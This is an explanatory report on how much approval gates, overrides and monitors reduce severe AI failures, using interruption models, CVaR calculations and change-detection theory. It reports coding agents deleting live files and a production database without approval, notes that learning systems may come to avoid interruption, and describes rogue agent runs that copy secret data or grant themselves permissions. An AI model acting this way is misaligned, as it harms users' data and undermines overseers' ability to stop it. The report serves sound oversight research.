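# How far approval gates and human overrides reduce the risk of severe AI failures

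## What approval gates and overrides are, and what they are expected to do

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it causes harm or is about to. Approval gates and overrides both place a person between the system's decision and its effect. An approval gate holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. An override lets a person stop, replace or reverse what a system is already doing. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, commonly offer both.

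*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The paper defines oversight as effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so effective oversight can still leave a good deal of risk. Approval gates and overrides are forms of what the paper calls real-time oversight, where someone acts on a single output before it does damage. The paper's framework also covers slower work, such as retraining a system after weeks of monitoring.

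### One command, with a gate and with an override

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted much of a live project in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The agent was clearing out an old test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the computer (TechRadar, *'I broke something'*). The clean-up followed them into the developer's working files and deleted about 55,550 files in all, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. The story is based on the developer's own account, in a post that has since disappeared, but its figures make a convenient worked example.

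Suppose first that a gate shows the developer the delete command and waits for approval before running it. Refusing the command prevents any loss, however long the developer takes to decide, while approving it deletes all 55,550 files. The developer could easily have approved it by mistake, because deleting an old test folder was part of the job and the command's text might not have shown the links that made the deletion dangerous.

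If the developer has only an override, the command starts at once and deletes roughly 540 files a second, assuming a steady rate. Suppose the developer takes 20 seconds to notice that the wrong folder is shrinking and another 10 to find the right window and stop the process. By then, about 16,000 files are gone. If the developer doesn't look up for two minutes, the command will already have finished.

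An approval gate acts before an action takes effect and either blocks it entirely or allows it. An override acts after the effect has begun and usually prevents only part of the harm. The drawback of a gate is that work stops at every request for approval. People seem to move from gates to overrides as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a usage study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps and interrupted the agent more often.

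Instructing an agent to ask first is neither a gate nor an override, because the agent can still act without approval. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent's prompt had included a warning about destructive actions. But the call required no confirmation, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

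### The terms, applied to the example

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has observed. In the Reddit case, the agent's policy is the rule by which it chose that delete command based on the task description, the folder listing and the earlier results. The combined policy is the behaviour that results from the system's policy and the human's interventions together. With a gate, it might be "delete the folder, unless the developer refuses". What happens to the files on the disk depends only on the combined policy.

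Three of the terms are lengths of time:

- Detection latency runs from the start of a fault to the moment someone able to act knows of it. In the override example it was 20 seconds.
- Response time runs from detection to the moment the intervention takes effect, here another 10 seconds.
- Time to harm runs from the start of a fault to damage that nobody can prevent any longer.

An override prevents damage only if detection latency plus response time is less than the time to harm. In the Reddit case, the time to harm varied by file, since the first live file was lost almost immediately and the last only near the end of the 103 seconds. Thirty seconds was too slow to save the first 16,000 files but fast enough to save the rest. At PocketOS, the whole loss took nine seconds.

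The matching measure for a gate is its catch rate, the share of harmful actions it blocks. The miss rate is the share it lets through. If 100 harmful delete commands reach the developer and the developer blocks 80, the catch rate is 80 per cent and the miss rate is 20 per cent.

Intervention reliability is the chance that an attempted override achieves its purpose. A stop key has failed if it ends the agent's session but leaves the delete command running in the background, even if the developer pressed it promptly. Reversal can also fail. Claude Code has an undo function, but it tracks only the changes that the agent makes with its own editing tools. It does not cover files that a shell command deletes, moves or copies, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, which cites the product's documentation. The developer could not restore the files from local version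 history either, because the clean-up had destroyed its stored contents too.

Activation probability is the chance that a human intervention takes effect when it is needed. Someone must notice the fault and decide to act, and the action must work. If the developer notices nine in ten faults early enough, acts on nine in ten of those, and the stop works in nine in ten of those attempts, the activation probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The intervention would therefore fail more than a quarter of the time, even though each step is fairly reliable.

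Severity is the size of the loss if nothing stops a harmful event. Firms have begun to grade it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale on which 0 is a reversible action confined to the local workspace, 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. The same command can differ in severity depending on the circumstances. If the developer had kept a current copy of the 48,218 files on another machine, deleting them would have been only a nuisance.

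Residual risk is the risk that remains with oversight in place. It consists of the harmful commands that the developer allows and the deletions that nobody stops in time, each weighted by severity.

### Measuring the worst losses

An average is a poor guide to residual risk where most runs go well and a few go very badly. Tail risk is the risk carried by those rare, very large losses. Two measures of it are in common use, and a short list is enough to show both. Imagine that the agent does the same clean-up job twenty times, and that the figures below are the hours of work needed to repair the damage after each run, sorted from best to worst:

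0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 40, 200

The losses total 260 hours and average 13. A loss quantile is the value that a given share of the losses does not exceed. Eighteen of the twenty losses, or 90 per cent, are 10 hours or less, so the 90 per cent quantile is 10 hours. Nineteen are 40 hours or less, so the 95 per cent quantile is 40 hours.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst x per cent of outcomes, for a chosen x. The worst 5 per cent of twenty runs is one run, which lost 200 hours, so CVaR at that level is 200 hours. The worst 10 per cent is two runs, which lost 200 and 40 hours, so CVaR is their average, 120 hours.

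The difference between the two measures shows when the worst case gets worse. Change the last figure from 200 to 2,000. The 95 per cent quantile does not move, because nineteen losses still lie at or below 40. CVaR over the worst 5 per cent jumps to 2,000. A quantile marks where the bad region begins and CVaR registers how bad things are inside it, which makes CVaR the better instrument for severe failures. (Some formulas average every loss at or above the quantile. On a list of twenty that can bring in an extra run and change the answer, so the figures here simply take the mean of the worst share.)

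CVaR can also stay the same while the average falls. An override that completely rescued the 10-hour and 40-hour runs would cut the average from 13 hours to 10.5 but leave CVaR over the worst 5 per cent unchanged.

### Duffey's claim

In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes judging an AI system by the whole spread of outcomes its policy produces, estimated by simulating the policy many times. Duffey treats approval gates and overrides as part of the policy being evaluated and does not assume that they guarantee anything. In a short passage on human intervention, Duffey writes that in a simple simulated environment an intervention can take the form of a gate or override that activates with some probability when conditions turn bad. Duffey claims that such mechanisms reduce tail risk but do not eliminate it, and that their effectiveness depends on detection latency, intervention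 reliability and the severity of the outcome.

The claim is plausible but thinly supported. The paper is a single-author preprint that Duffey posted on 5 January 2026. It gives detailed results, with confidence intervals, for another test that compares a cautious policy with an aggressive one. It gives no numbers for the human intervention test, not even the activation probability, the latency, or the CVaR with and without the human. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the simulated human removed a tenth of the tail risk or nine tenths. Even a full set of figures would describe only the simulated world and its assumptions, a limit Duffey states for the method as a whole.

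If the activation probability is below one and the harm in the missed cases is large, it follows fairly directly that approval gates and overrides do not eliminate the risk. Whether they reduce it is less obvious, as the twenty runs above showed. Evidence of how much they reduce it has to come from studies of real reviewers and real stopping mechanisms.

### Why a veto looks like a ceiling

Many people would expect more from a human with a veto. A system behind a gate may propose something terrible, but it does no harm unless a person also makes the mistake of approving it. The person's job looks easy, because refusing takes a single keystroke and no knowledge of how the system works inside. Anyone in doubt can refuse, which usually causes only a delay. On this view, the worst possible outcome is the worst thing a sensible person would knowingly permit, however bad the system's policy is.

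The intuition appears in a later example in Duffey's own paper, where an agent can act, abort, or hand the decision to a human supervisor. The example assumes that handing over removes the catastrophic risk of acting alone, at a fixed cost. This treats the supervisor as a perfect safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier passage.

A veto would indeed put a ceiling on the losses if four conditions held on every occasion:

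1. The person is always asked. Every action that could do serious harm comes to the gate, or, for an override, into view.
2. The person is always in time. The answer or the stop arrives before the damage.
3. The person is always right, and lets no seriously harmful action through.
4. The person is always obeyed. A refused action does not run or reach the same end by another route, and a stopped process stops.

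The first condition often fails because people tire of the prompts. For a long time, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Some turned the gate off. By Anthropic's count, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At PocketOS, the provider's interface had no approval gate.

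A gate meets the second condition by design, provided that waiting is harmless. An override must take effect before the harm occurs, every time. The third condition is hard for a reviewer to meet, given that paid testers in an experiment by Anthropic refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they were shown. The fourth condition concerns the machinery. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) count a malfunctioning stop button among the "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence over a system. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

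According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to avert the risk. These conditions overlap with the earlier list. Being asked and being obeyed are both forms of causal power. Being right depends on the other three conditions, since a reviewer can approve a harmful command because they don't understand it, are bored or don't care. Sterz and colleagues don't list time separately, but knowledge partly covers it, because the overseer must know when to act as well as what to do.

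The larger difference is one of degree. Sterz and colleagues require sufficient causal power and sufficient knowledge, and explicitly allow the overseer to be unsure or even ignorant of some aspects of the situation. A ceiling on losses leaves no room for such gaps. A developer who refuses 95 of every 100 harmful commands is a good reviewer by most standards, but still lets five run.

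## The human as part of the policy: the model and a worked example

Calculating the loss from those five commands requires a model that includes both the reviewer and the system. A simple model of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The model was designed for stop buttons, but it also applies to approval gates.

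### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), consider a system that works in real time while a person stands by with a big red button. They describe an interruption in three parts:

- The trigger, I, depends on everything that has happened so far and takes a value from 0 to 1. It might be 1 when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when someone sends a signal by remote control.
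- The probability, θ (theta), limits how often a triggered interruption goes ahead.
- The interruption policy replaces the system's own policy during an interruption. It might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop moving.

At each step, the system follows the interruption policy with probability I × θ and its own policy the rest of the time. For any action a:

P(a) = I × θ × P(a under the interruption policy) + (1 − I × θ) × P(a under the system's own policy)

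Suppose the system's own policy would delete a folder with probability 0.8, and the interruption policy never deletes anything. If I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the system follows its own policy with probability 0.1, so the chance of a deletion at that step is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The rule that turns the system's own policy into this combined policy is called the interruption operator.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) restates the scheme for several systems learning side by side. It also simplifies the trigger, which is 1 if someone has pushed the STOP button and 0 if nobody has.

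Orseau and Armstrong point out that I and θ in the original model give the chance that the system obeys once somebody has pressed the button. This report calls that chance intervention reliability. It doesn't include the chance that somebody presses the button in the first place. To represent human oversight as a whole, I × θ has to stand for the full activation probability, which also covers noticing the fault and deciding to act. The formula stays the same, but the value of I × θ will usually be lower.

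Even the narrow version of θ is deliberately set below 1, because a learning system that is always interrupted in a certain situation may never learn the best behaviour there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start lower and rise towards 1. In one of their proofs, for an idealised agent, θ at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of triggered interruptions at the millionth step. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that similar schedules allow for the worst case, where someone tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

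### Writing the override and the gate in this form

An override fits the model directly. In the case of the developer whose agent was deleting live files, I is 0 until the developer presses the stop key and 1 from then on. θ is the chance that the key stops the deletion, and the interruption policy is to do nothing. The operator only changes what the system does next, so the 16,000 files deleted in the first 30 seconds stay deleted. Recovering them would require an interruption policy that restores files, and copies to restore them from.

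Modelling a gate requires treating the proposal as a separate step, because the trigger depends on what has already happened, while a reviewer judges an action that has not happened yet. The agent first proposes a command, which becomes part of the history, and the next step either runs or discards it. The trigger, I, is 1 whenever a harmful command is waiting, θ is the catch rate, and the interruption policy is to discard the command. If an agent would run a disastrous command in one task out of 100, a gate with a 90 per cent catch rate brings that down to one in 1,000.

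Real reviewers also refuse harmless commands. The model can represent this with a second, smaller θ for those commands. These refusals make the combined policy slower without making it safer.

In both cases the trigger describes what the person will do, which may differ from what the situation needs. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of Adam, a passenger in a self-driving car who sometimes takes over to brake. His trigger is 1 when his car is going fast and the car behind is at a safe distance. If the car behind is too close, he doesn't brake for fear of a collision, so the trigger is 0 at any speed. A model that set the trigger to 1 in every dangerous moment would include interventions Adam would never make.

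### Noticed, decided, effective

The earlier activation probability of 73 per cent came from multiplying three 90 per cent rates, one each for noticing the fault, deciding to act and the action working.

Multiplying the three rates is always correct if each is conditional on success at the stage before it. The second rate must come from faults that someone noticed, and the third from faults that someone noticed and acted on. In practice, the rates often come from different sources, such as a monitoring test, a staff survey and a check of the stop button. Multiplying those is safe only if the stages succeed or fail independently, which can be untrue for several reasons.

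Some faults are harder than others at every stage. Suppose half of all faults are obvious, and every stage succeeds with them. The other half are subtle, and each of the three stages succeeds with them 80 per cent of the time. Each stage then succeeds 90 per cent of the time on average, and the product of the three averages is 73 per cent. The true activation probability is the average of 100 per cent and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 76 per cent. The product is slightly pessimistic overall, but it doesn't show that the human fails to stop nearly half of the subtle faults. If those faults are also the most damaging, both figures greatly understate the risk.

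The stages also share one time limit. Suppose damage becomes irreversible after 70 seconds, and detection and response each take either 10 or 50 seconds, independently and with equal chance. Neither stage is ever too slow on its own, so separate tests would pass both. But one time in four both are slow, and the intervention comes too late, at 100 seconds. Multiplying the stages' separate success rates would therefore give 100 per cent, although the intervention succeeds only 75 per cent of the time.

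The same problem arises when a deployment has several safeguards. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) measures the factor by which a set of controls cuts the chance of catastrophe before a deadline. It allows the factors for separate controls to be multiplied as an approximation when each acts on a different link in the chain of failure. Controls that overlap or depend on each other need a joint model, because multiplying their factors would count the same protection twice. A gate that cuts disasters tenfold and an override that cuts them tenfold would together cut them a hundredfold if they were separate. If both rely on the same developer, who doesn't know what a Windows junction is, the second may add very little.

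Their own joint model follows the system as it moves at random between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. In one example, a warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data has 0.75 seconds to avoid a collision. The controls cut the probability of catastrophe by a factor of 1.527, to 0.506, which implies about 0.77 without them. The inputs are illustrative defaults, so these figures are not estimates for actual robots. The model's advantage is that it accounts for late detection leaving less time for containment, which a product of three separate rates can't do.

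### Measuring the whole chain at once

Another way to avoid multiplying is to measure the end result directly. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, do this for autonomous cyber defence agents, which detect attacks on a network and respond to them, for example by cutting off a server. They define an intervention probability:

P_int = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time limit, given how much autonomy the agent has and the moment in question

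This is close to the activation probability, but it also requires a qualified person and sets an explicit deadline. Kang and colleagues propose estimating it from logs of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, records of whether the override channel was available, and confirmation that someone was on call. It varies with what the agent has permission to do. Their scale of permissions runs from an advisory state, in effect an approval gate, through reversible and then high-impact automatic actions, to a complete halt.

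One of the paper's hypothetical scenarios illustrates the deadline. After maintenance, a computer clock drifts and people's login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. The case reaches a human only after the revocation, so the deployment fails the test of human control even though it had a human and a procedure. The paper reports no measured value of P_int from a working security team.

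The measure depends heavily on the time limit. At PocketOS, the database was gone after nine seconds, but with a limit of one minute, an override after 30 seconds would have counted as a success. Kang and colleagues base the pass mark on the 95th percentile of the override delay, so a deployment can pass even if the slowest 5% of overrides take an hour.

Logs also show when people intervened but not when intervention was needed. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model a human who tries to take control from a robot and succeeds with some probability. They suggest estimating that probability as the share of occasions when the human took over, among all those when the robot was in control and had not asked for help. The robot was presumably doing fine on many of those occasions, so a low share could mean either an inattentive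 human or a good robot. Activation probability concerns only the occasions when intervention was needed, so somebody has to identify those first.

### Duffey's method and its test environment

Duffey also measures the end result, but in simulation. The steps are as follows:

1. Write down a random model of the world, including how often things go wrong.
2. Fix the policy, along with any rules for human approval or override.
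3. Run the two together many times and record the total gain or loss of each run.
4. Count the share of runs that break a stated limit. This is the violation probability.
5. Calculate CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of runs.

A policy is admissible if both numbers are below ceilings the institution has chosen. Average performance matters only for choosing between admissible policies.

The test environment can be solved with a pocket calculator. A run has 20 steps and starts in a normal state. At each step there is a 2 per cent chance that conditions turn adverse for the rest of the run. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 for each normal step and loses 2 for each adverse step. It also loses 10 once, when conditions turn adverse. A run is a violation if its total is −40 or less.

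Everything depends on k, the number of normal steps before the turn. A run with k normal steps has 20 − k adverse ones, so its total is

1.2k − 2(20 − k) − 10 = 3.2k − 50

That is −40 or less when k is 0, 1, 2 or 3, meaning conditions turn in one of the first four steps. The chance of getting through four steps safely is 0.98⁴, so the violation probability is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 0.0776. Duffey ran 200,000 simulations and got 0.07818.

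For CVaR, start with the worst run and work down until 5 per cent of the probability is used up. A turn at the first step loses 50 and has probability 0.02. A turn at the second loses 46.8 and has probability 0.0196. That leaves 0.0104, which comes from runs that turn at the third step and lose 43.6. The average is

(0.02 × 50 + 0.0196 × 46.8 + 0.0104 × 43.6) / 0.05 = 47.4

The simulation gave 47.443. The CVaR formula printed in the paper differs slightly because it includes every run tied at the cut-off, and it would give 46.8 here. That is outside the paper's confidence interval of 47.358 to 47.531, so the reported figure was probably calculated as shown above.

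Duffey compares this policy with a cautious one that earns only 1.0 per normal step but avoids the one-off loss of 10. Calculated exactly, the averages are almost the same, at 8.8 for the aggressive policy and 8.9 for the cautious one. But the cautious policy's violation probability is just 0.02, and its CVaR is 37.6.

### Adding the human

The same arithmetic gives the figures missing from Duffey's passage on human intervention, once we specify how the human behaves. Suppose the aggressive policy runs under an override that takes effect after d adverse steps and works with probability r. If it works, the system sits idle for the rest of the run, earning and losing nothing. If it fails, nobody tries again. A gate differs only in that a refusal comes at the moment conditions turn, before the loss of 10. If the reviewer misses that moment, the run continues as though there were no gate.

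The override and gate figures below were calculated from these rules and do not come from Duffey's paper. The last column is the average total per run, where higher is better.

| Policy and oversight | Violation probability | CVaR, worst 5% | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, no human | 0.0776 | 47.4 | 8.8 |
| Override, r = 0.9, after 17 steps | 0.0776 | 43.5 | 9.0 |
| Override, r = 0.9, after 15 steps | 0.0258 | 40.1 | 9.3 |
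| Override, r = 0.9, after 14 steps | 0.0078 | 38.4 | 9.5 |
| Override, r = 0.9, after 5 steps | 0.0078 | 25.6 | 12.7 |
| Override, r = 0.9, at once | 0.0078 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Override, r = 1, after 5 steps | 0 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| Gate catching 90% | 0.0078 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Cautious, no human | 0.0200 | 37.6 | 8.9 |

An override that takes effect after five steps and works nine times in ten prevents 90 per cent of violations but cuts CVaR by only 46 per cent, from 47.4 to 25.6. The worst 5 per cent of runs includes those where the override failed, which make up 1.8 per cent of all runs and lose 36 on average. In the other 3.2 per cent, the override worked, but the runs still lost about 19.5 because the loss of 10 and five bad steps had already happened. The fall in violations alone would therefore overstate the reduction in tail risk.

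In the table, a gate, an override that acts at once, one that takes five steps and one that takes fourteen all have exactly the same violation probability, 0.0078, but their CVaRs range from 15.0 to 38.4. Violation probability measures only whether a run crossed the line at −40, and all four keep every successfully stopped run from crossing it. An institution that judged its oversight by this number alone would have no reason to pay for a faster response.

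With a little more delay, the violation probability rises abruptly. If conditions turn at the first step and the override takes effect after 15 adverse steps, the run has lost 10 plus 15 × 2, which is exactly 40, so it still counts as a violation even though the override worked as intended. At 17 steps, the same happens whenever conditions turn in the first four steps, and the violation probability returns to 0.0776, its value without the human. CVaR changes more smoothly, from 38.4 at 14 steps to 43.5 at 17, and still reflects some benefit from the losses that the latest override prevented.

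An aggressive system whose human override is 90 per cent reliable but takes effect only after 15 steps also has more violations and a higher CVaR than a cautious system with no human. In this environment, at least, making the system more cautious reduces risk more than adding a late override. The aggressive system has a slightly better average, 9.3 against 8.9, so someone might still choose it.

CVaR has a blind spot of its own. A perfectly reliable override after five steps scores 19.0, and an instant one that fails a tenth of the time scores 19.8, so over the worst 5 per cent of runs they look nearly equal. Over the worst 1 per cent they are far apart, at 20 and 43.3. The first can never lose more than 20, whereas the second can still lose 50, the same as with no human. For severe failures the choice of percentage matters a good deal, and it is worth reporting more than one. (Even 50 is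 a mild worst case, since real losses can be heavy-tailed, with a few that dwarf all the rest.)

Some features of the example favour the human. The only penalty for idling is the lost earnings, and nobody ever stops a run that was going well. So every form of oversight in the table improves the average, but real oversight may not. The figure of 90 per cent also makes the gate reviewer's job look easier than it is. The aggressive policy takes the same action at every step and only the conditions around it change, so a reviewer who saw just the proposed action could not tell when to refuse it.

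### What the calculation assumes

In the table, the human has the same reliability at every step of every run. Banik and Hovakimyan vary it in a simulated task of bringing a small drone down to a target height, where the chance that the human successfully takes over is 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end. They chose these values by hand and leave matching them to real operators for future work. Still, an operator's attention plausibly varies during a task, and the timing can matter more than the average.

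In Duffey's environment, early faults do the most damage because they leave the most time for losses to build up. A supervisor who is still settling in at the first step might miss every fault that starts then, but stop every later one after five adverse steps. This supervisor handles 94 per cent of all faults, compared with 90 per cent for the supervisor in the table. Yet the violation probability is 0.02 instead of 0.0078, and CVaR is 31.0 instead of 25.6, because the missed faults are the most damaging ones. Even an accurate average success rate would therefore rank the two supervisors in the wrong order.

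The calculation also assumes independence in two places. First, trouble has the same 2 per cent chance of starting at every normal step, whatever has happened before. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found signs that the errors of real agents cluster. In one session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code containing that step.

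To test for clustering more widely, Yan and colleagues compared statistical models that took earlier incidents into account with models that didn't. Those that did made better predictions on new data, both for coding sessions and for 950 task runs with conflicting goals. The evidence is tentative. The coding test had only 52 incidents in 78 sessions, the labels were provisional, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. If the pattern holds, a first small error is a reason to watch more closely, and a human who is busy with one fault may face the next sooner than a constant rate implies. Their model of when to take back control assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. They acknowledge that with a delay, incidents could pile up before anyone reacts.

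The other place is the human's mistakes. In the table, the reviewer has only one chance to refuse, when conditions turn. With a real gate, the reviewer would decide again at the next step. If the reviewer had a 90 per cent chance of refusing each time, regardless of earlier answers, CVaR would fall from 15.0 to about 2.3, and violations would almost disappear, since each would take at least 15 misses in a row.

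That result is hard to believe. Someone who approves a harmful action because it looks routine will probably approve the next one for the same reason. If the second answer always repeats the first, asking again adds nothing and CVaR stays at 15.0. For any real reviewer, CVaR lies somewhere between 2.3 and 15.0, and we can't work out where from a catch rate measured on single, unrelated requests. The same doubt applies to stopping. Orseau and Armstrong draw each interruption independently, so in their model a button that fails once may well work at the next step, but a real button with a broken connection will fail every time.

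Finally, the system in the example takes the same action at every step, with or without a human. That is reasonable for a program whose behaviour is fixed before deployment. But a system that keeps learning may come to avoid interruptions, which was the worry that led Orseau and Armstrong to define the operator. The values of r and d would then change as the system learned, and figures from an earlier simulation would no longer describe the combined policy.

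## Detection: how long a fault runs before anyone knows

The simulated example used a preset delay before an override took effect. In a real system, the first part of that delay is detection latency, which can range from seconds to months.

### From the fault to someone who can act

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the matter to a person. When a person has to decide, detection involves four steps, and each can lose time:

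1. The fault leaves a trace. A wrong action can look exactly like a right one until its consequences appear. The delete command in the Reddit case looked like an ordinary clean-up, so the first clear sign of trouble was the disappearance of live files.
2. A monitor or a person reads the trace. A tool that scans the logs once an hour adds half an hour on average. If only a person reads them, and that person works weekdays, a fault that starts on Friday night may run until Monday.
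3. The monitor raises an alarm. One odd event rarely proves anything, so a cautious monitor waits for more evidence while the fault continues.
4. Someone able to act believes the alarm. It may reach a person with no authority to stop the system, or one who has already seen dozens of false alarms that week.

An approval gate avoids the first two delays because the request shows a person the action. But a reviewer tired from handling many requests may still miss the harm.

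### How much evidence an alarm needs

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of the third step, called quickest change detection. It deals with a stream of measurements that follows one pattern while a process is healthy and another after a fault begins at an unknown time. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the fault begins but rarely before it.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the earliest detection methods to industrial quality control. Shewhart's control chart compared each new measurement with fixed limits without using earlier ones, which made it slow to pick up small changes. Page instead proposed adding up the evidence over time, a method known as CUSUM (cumulative sum).

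Suppose a healthy agent's commands fail one time in five, and a faulty agent's commands fail two times in five. A single failed command is then weak evidence of a fault. CUSUM gives each command a score, the natural logarithm of its probability under a fault divided by its probability without one:

- A failed command scores ln(0.4 / 0.2), or 0.69.
- A successful command scores ln(0.6 / 0.8), or −0.29.

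The monitor keeps a running total of the scores for the agent's commands, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. While the agent is healthy, the average score is about −0.09 per command, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the fault begins, the average is about +0.1 and the total climbs. Without the reset, a long healthy spell would build up a large negative total and delay the alarm once a fault began.

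These scores are measured in nats. The average gain per step after the fault, here 0.1 nats, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures how different the faulty behaviour looks from normal behaviour. A fault that looks almost normal yields very little evidence per step.

Lorden set a limit in 1971 on how fast any such method can be. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first theory of change detection that plans for the worst case. He measured delay as the average number of steps from the fault to the alarm, assuming that the fault starts at the worst possible moment and follows the least helpful measurements. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, when false alarms are rare this delay is at least about

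ln(average steps between false alarms) / (nats gained per step)

CUSUM approaches this floor as false alarms become rarer, so nobody can do much better by inventing a cleverer rule for the same measurements.

Suppose a designer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps and a fault yields 0.1 nats of evidence per step. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the delay is at least about 92 steps. To halve this minimum to 46 by lowering the threshold alone, the designer would have to accept a false alarm every 100 steps, a hundred times as often as before, because the logarithm of 100 is half that of 10,000. A better source of evidence, yielding 0.2 nats per step, would also halve the minimum delay without adding false alarms.

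By contrast, cutting false alarms from one per 10,000 steps to one per million adds only 46 steps to the delay, for a total of 138. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast the system works. At one step a minute, the 92-step delay at the higher false alarm rate lasts about an hour and a half. If each deletion in the Reddit case counted as a step, it would last less than a fifth of a second.

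The floor applies to an average, and single runs vary widely. Both surveys illustrate the theory with a noisy measurement whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1, which yields only 0.005 nats of information per measurement. In the run that Xie and colleagues plot, the shift came at measurement 500 and CUSUM raised the alarm 60 measurements later. A lower threshold would have caught the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at measurement 112. In the run that Veeravalli and Banerjee plot, a different rule took about 500 measurements to detect the same shift.

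Many AI agents work on tasks that end, so a designer may care more about the chance of any false alarm during a run than about the average time between false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a similar lower bound on detection delay for that case. The bound again grows with the logarithm of how rare false alarms must be, and also with the logarithm of the run's length.

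The basic theory also assumes that the designer knows what the measurements look like before and after the fault. That is reasonable for a worn machine part but much less so for an AI agent that fails in a way nobody has seen before, so real monitors are likely to take longer than the theoretical minimum to detect a fault.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how quickly detectors notice that a language model has begun to make things up, using a test set of 2,700 generated texts. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Itkin put the shortest possible delay at 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught. An invented passage lasts about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm tended to arrive around the time such a passage would end.

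Every detector also missed more than two thirds of the cases. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the floor comes from a simplified statistical model that Itkin admits fits the data poorly. The miss rate doesn't depend on that model, and it is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on an alarm.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

False alarms also affect the fourth step, in which somebody has to believe the alarm. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a fault. A monitor flags 90 per cent of the faulty runs and 1 per cent of the healthy ones, which sounds like a good monitor. In 100,000 runs:

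- 100 are faulty, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are healthy, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

Catching more faults would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor flagged all 100 faulty runs, that share would rise only to 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. But fewer false alarms mean a longer wait for evidence, as seen with CUSUM.

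Serious faults may be much rarer than one in 1,000. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), a comparison of incidents at three AI companies, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions of security tests in 2026 and at first found three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. If each incident took up one session, the rate is about one in 47,000 sessions. The monitor in the example would have raised roughly 1,400 false alarms to find those three. Staff can check that many in a planned review, but a person on call at night would probably stop trusting the alarms.

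### Measuring when a monitor fires

Most tests of monitors for AI agents record whether a monitor flagged a bad run, but not when. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) records both. It contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, averaging about 13 steps. Some are rogue runs, in which the agent oversteps its task, for example by copying secret data or giving itself extra permissions.

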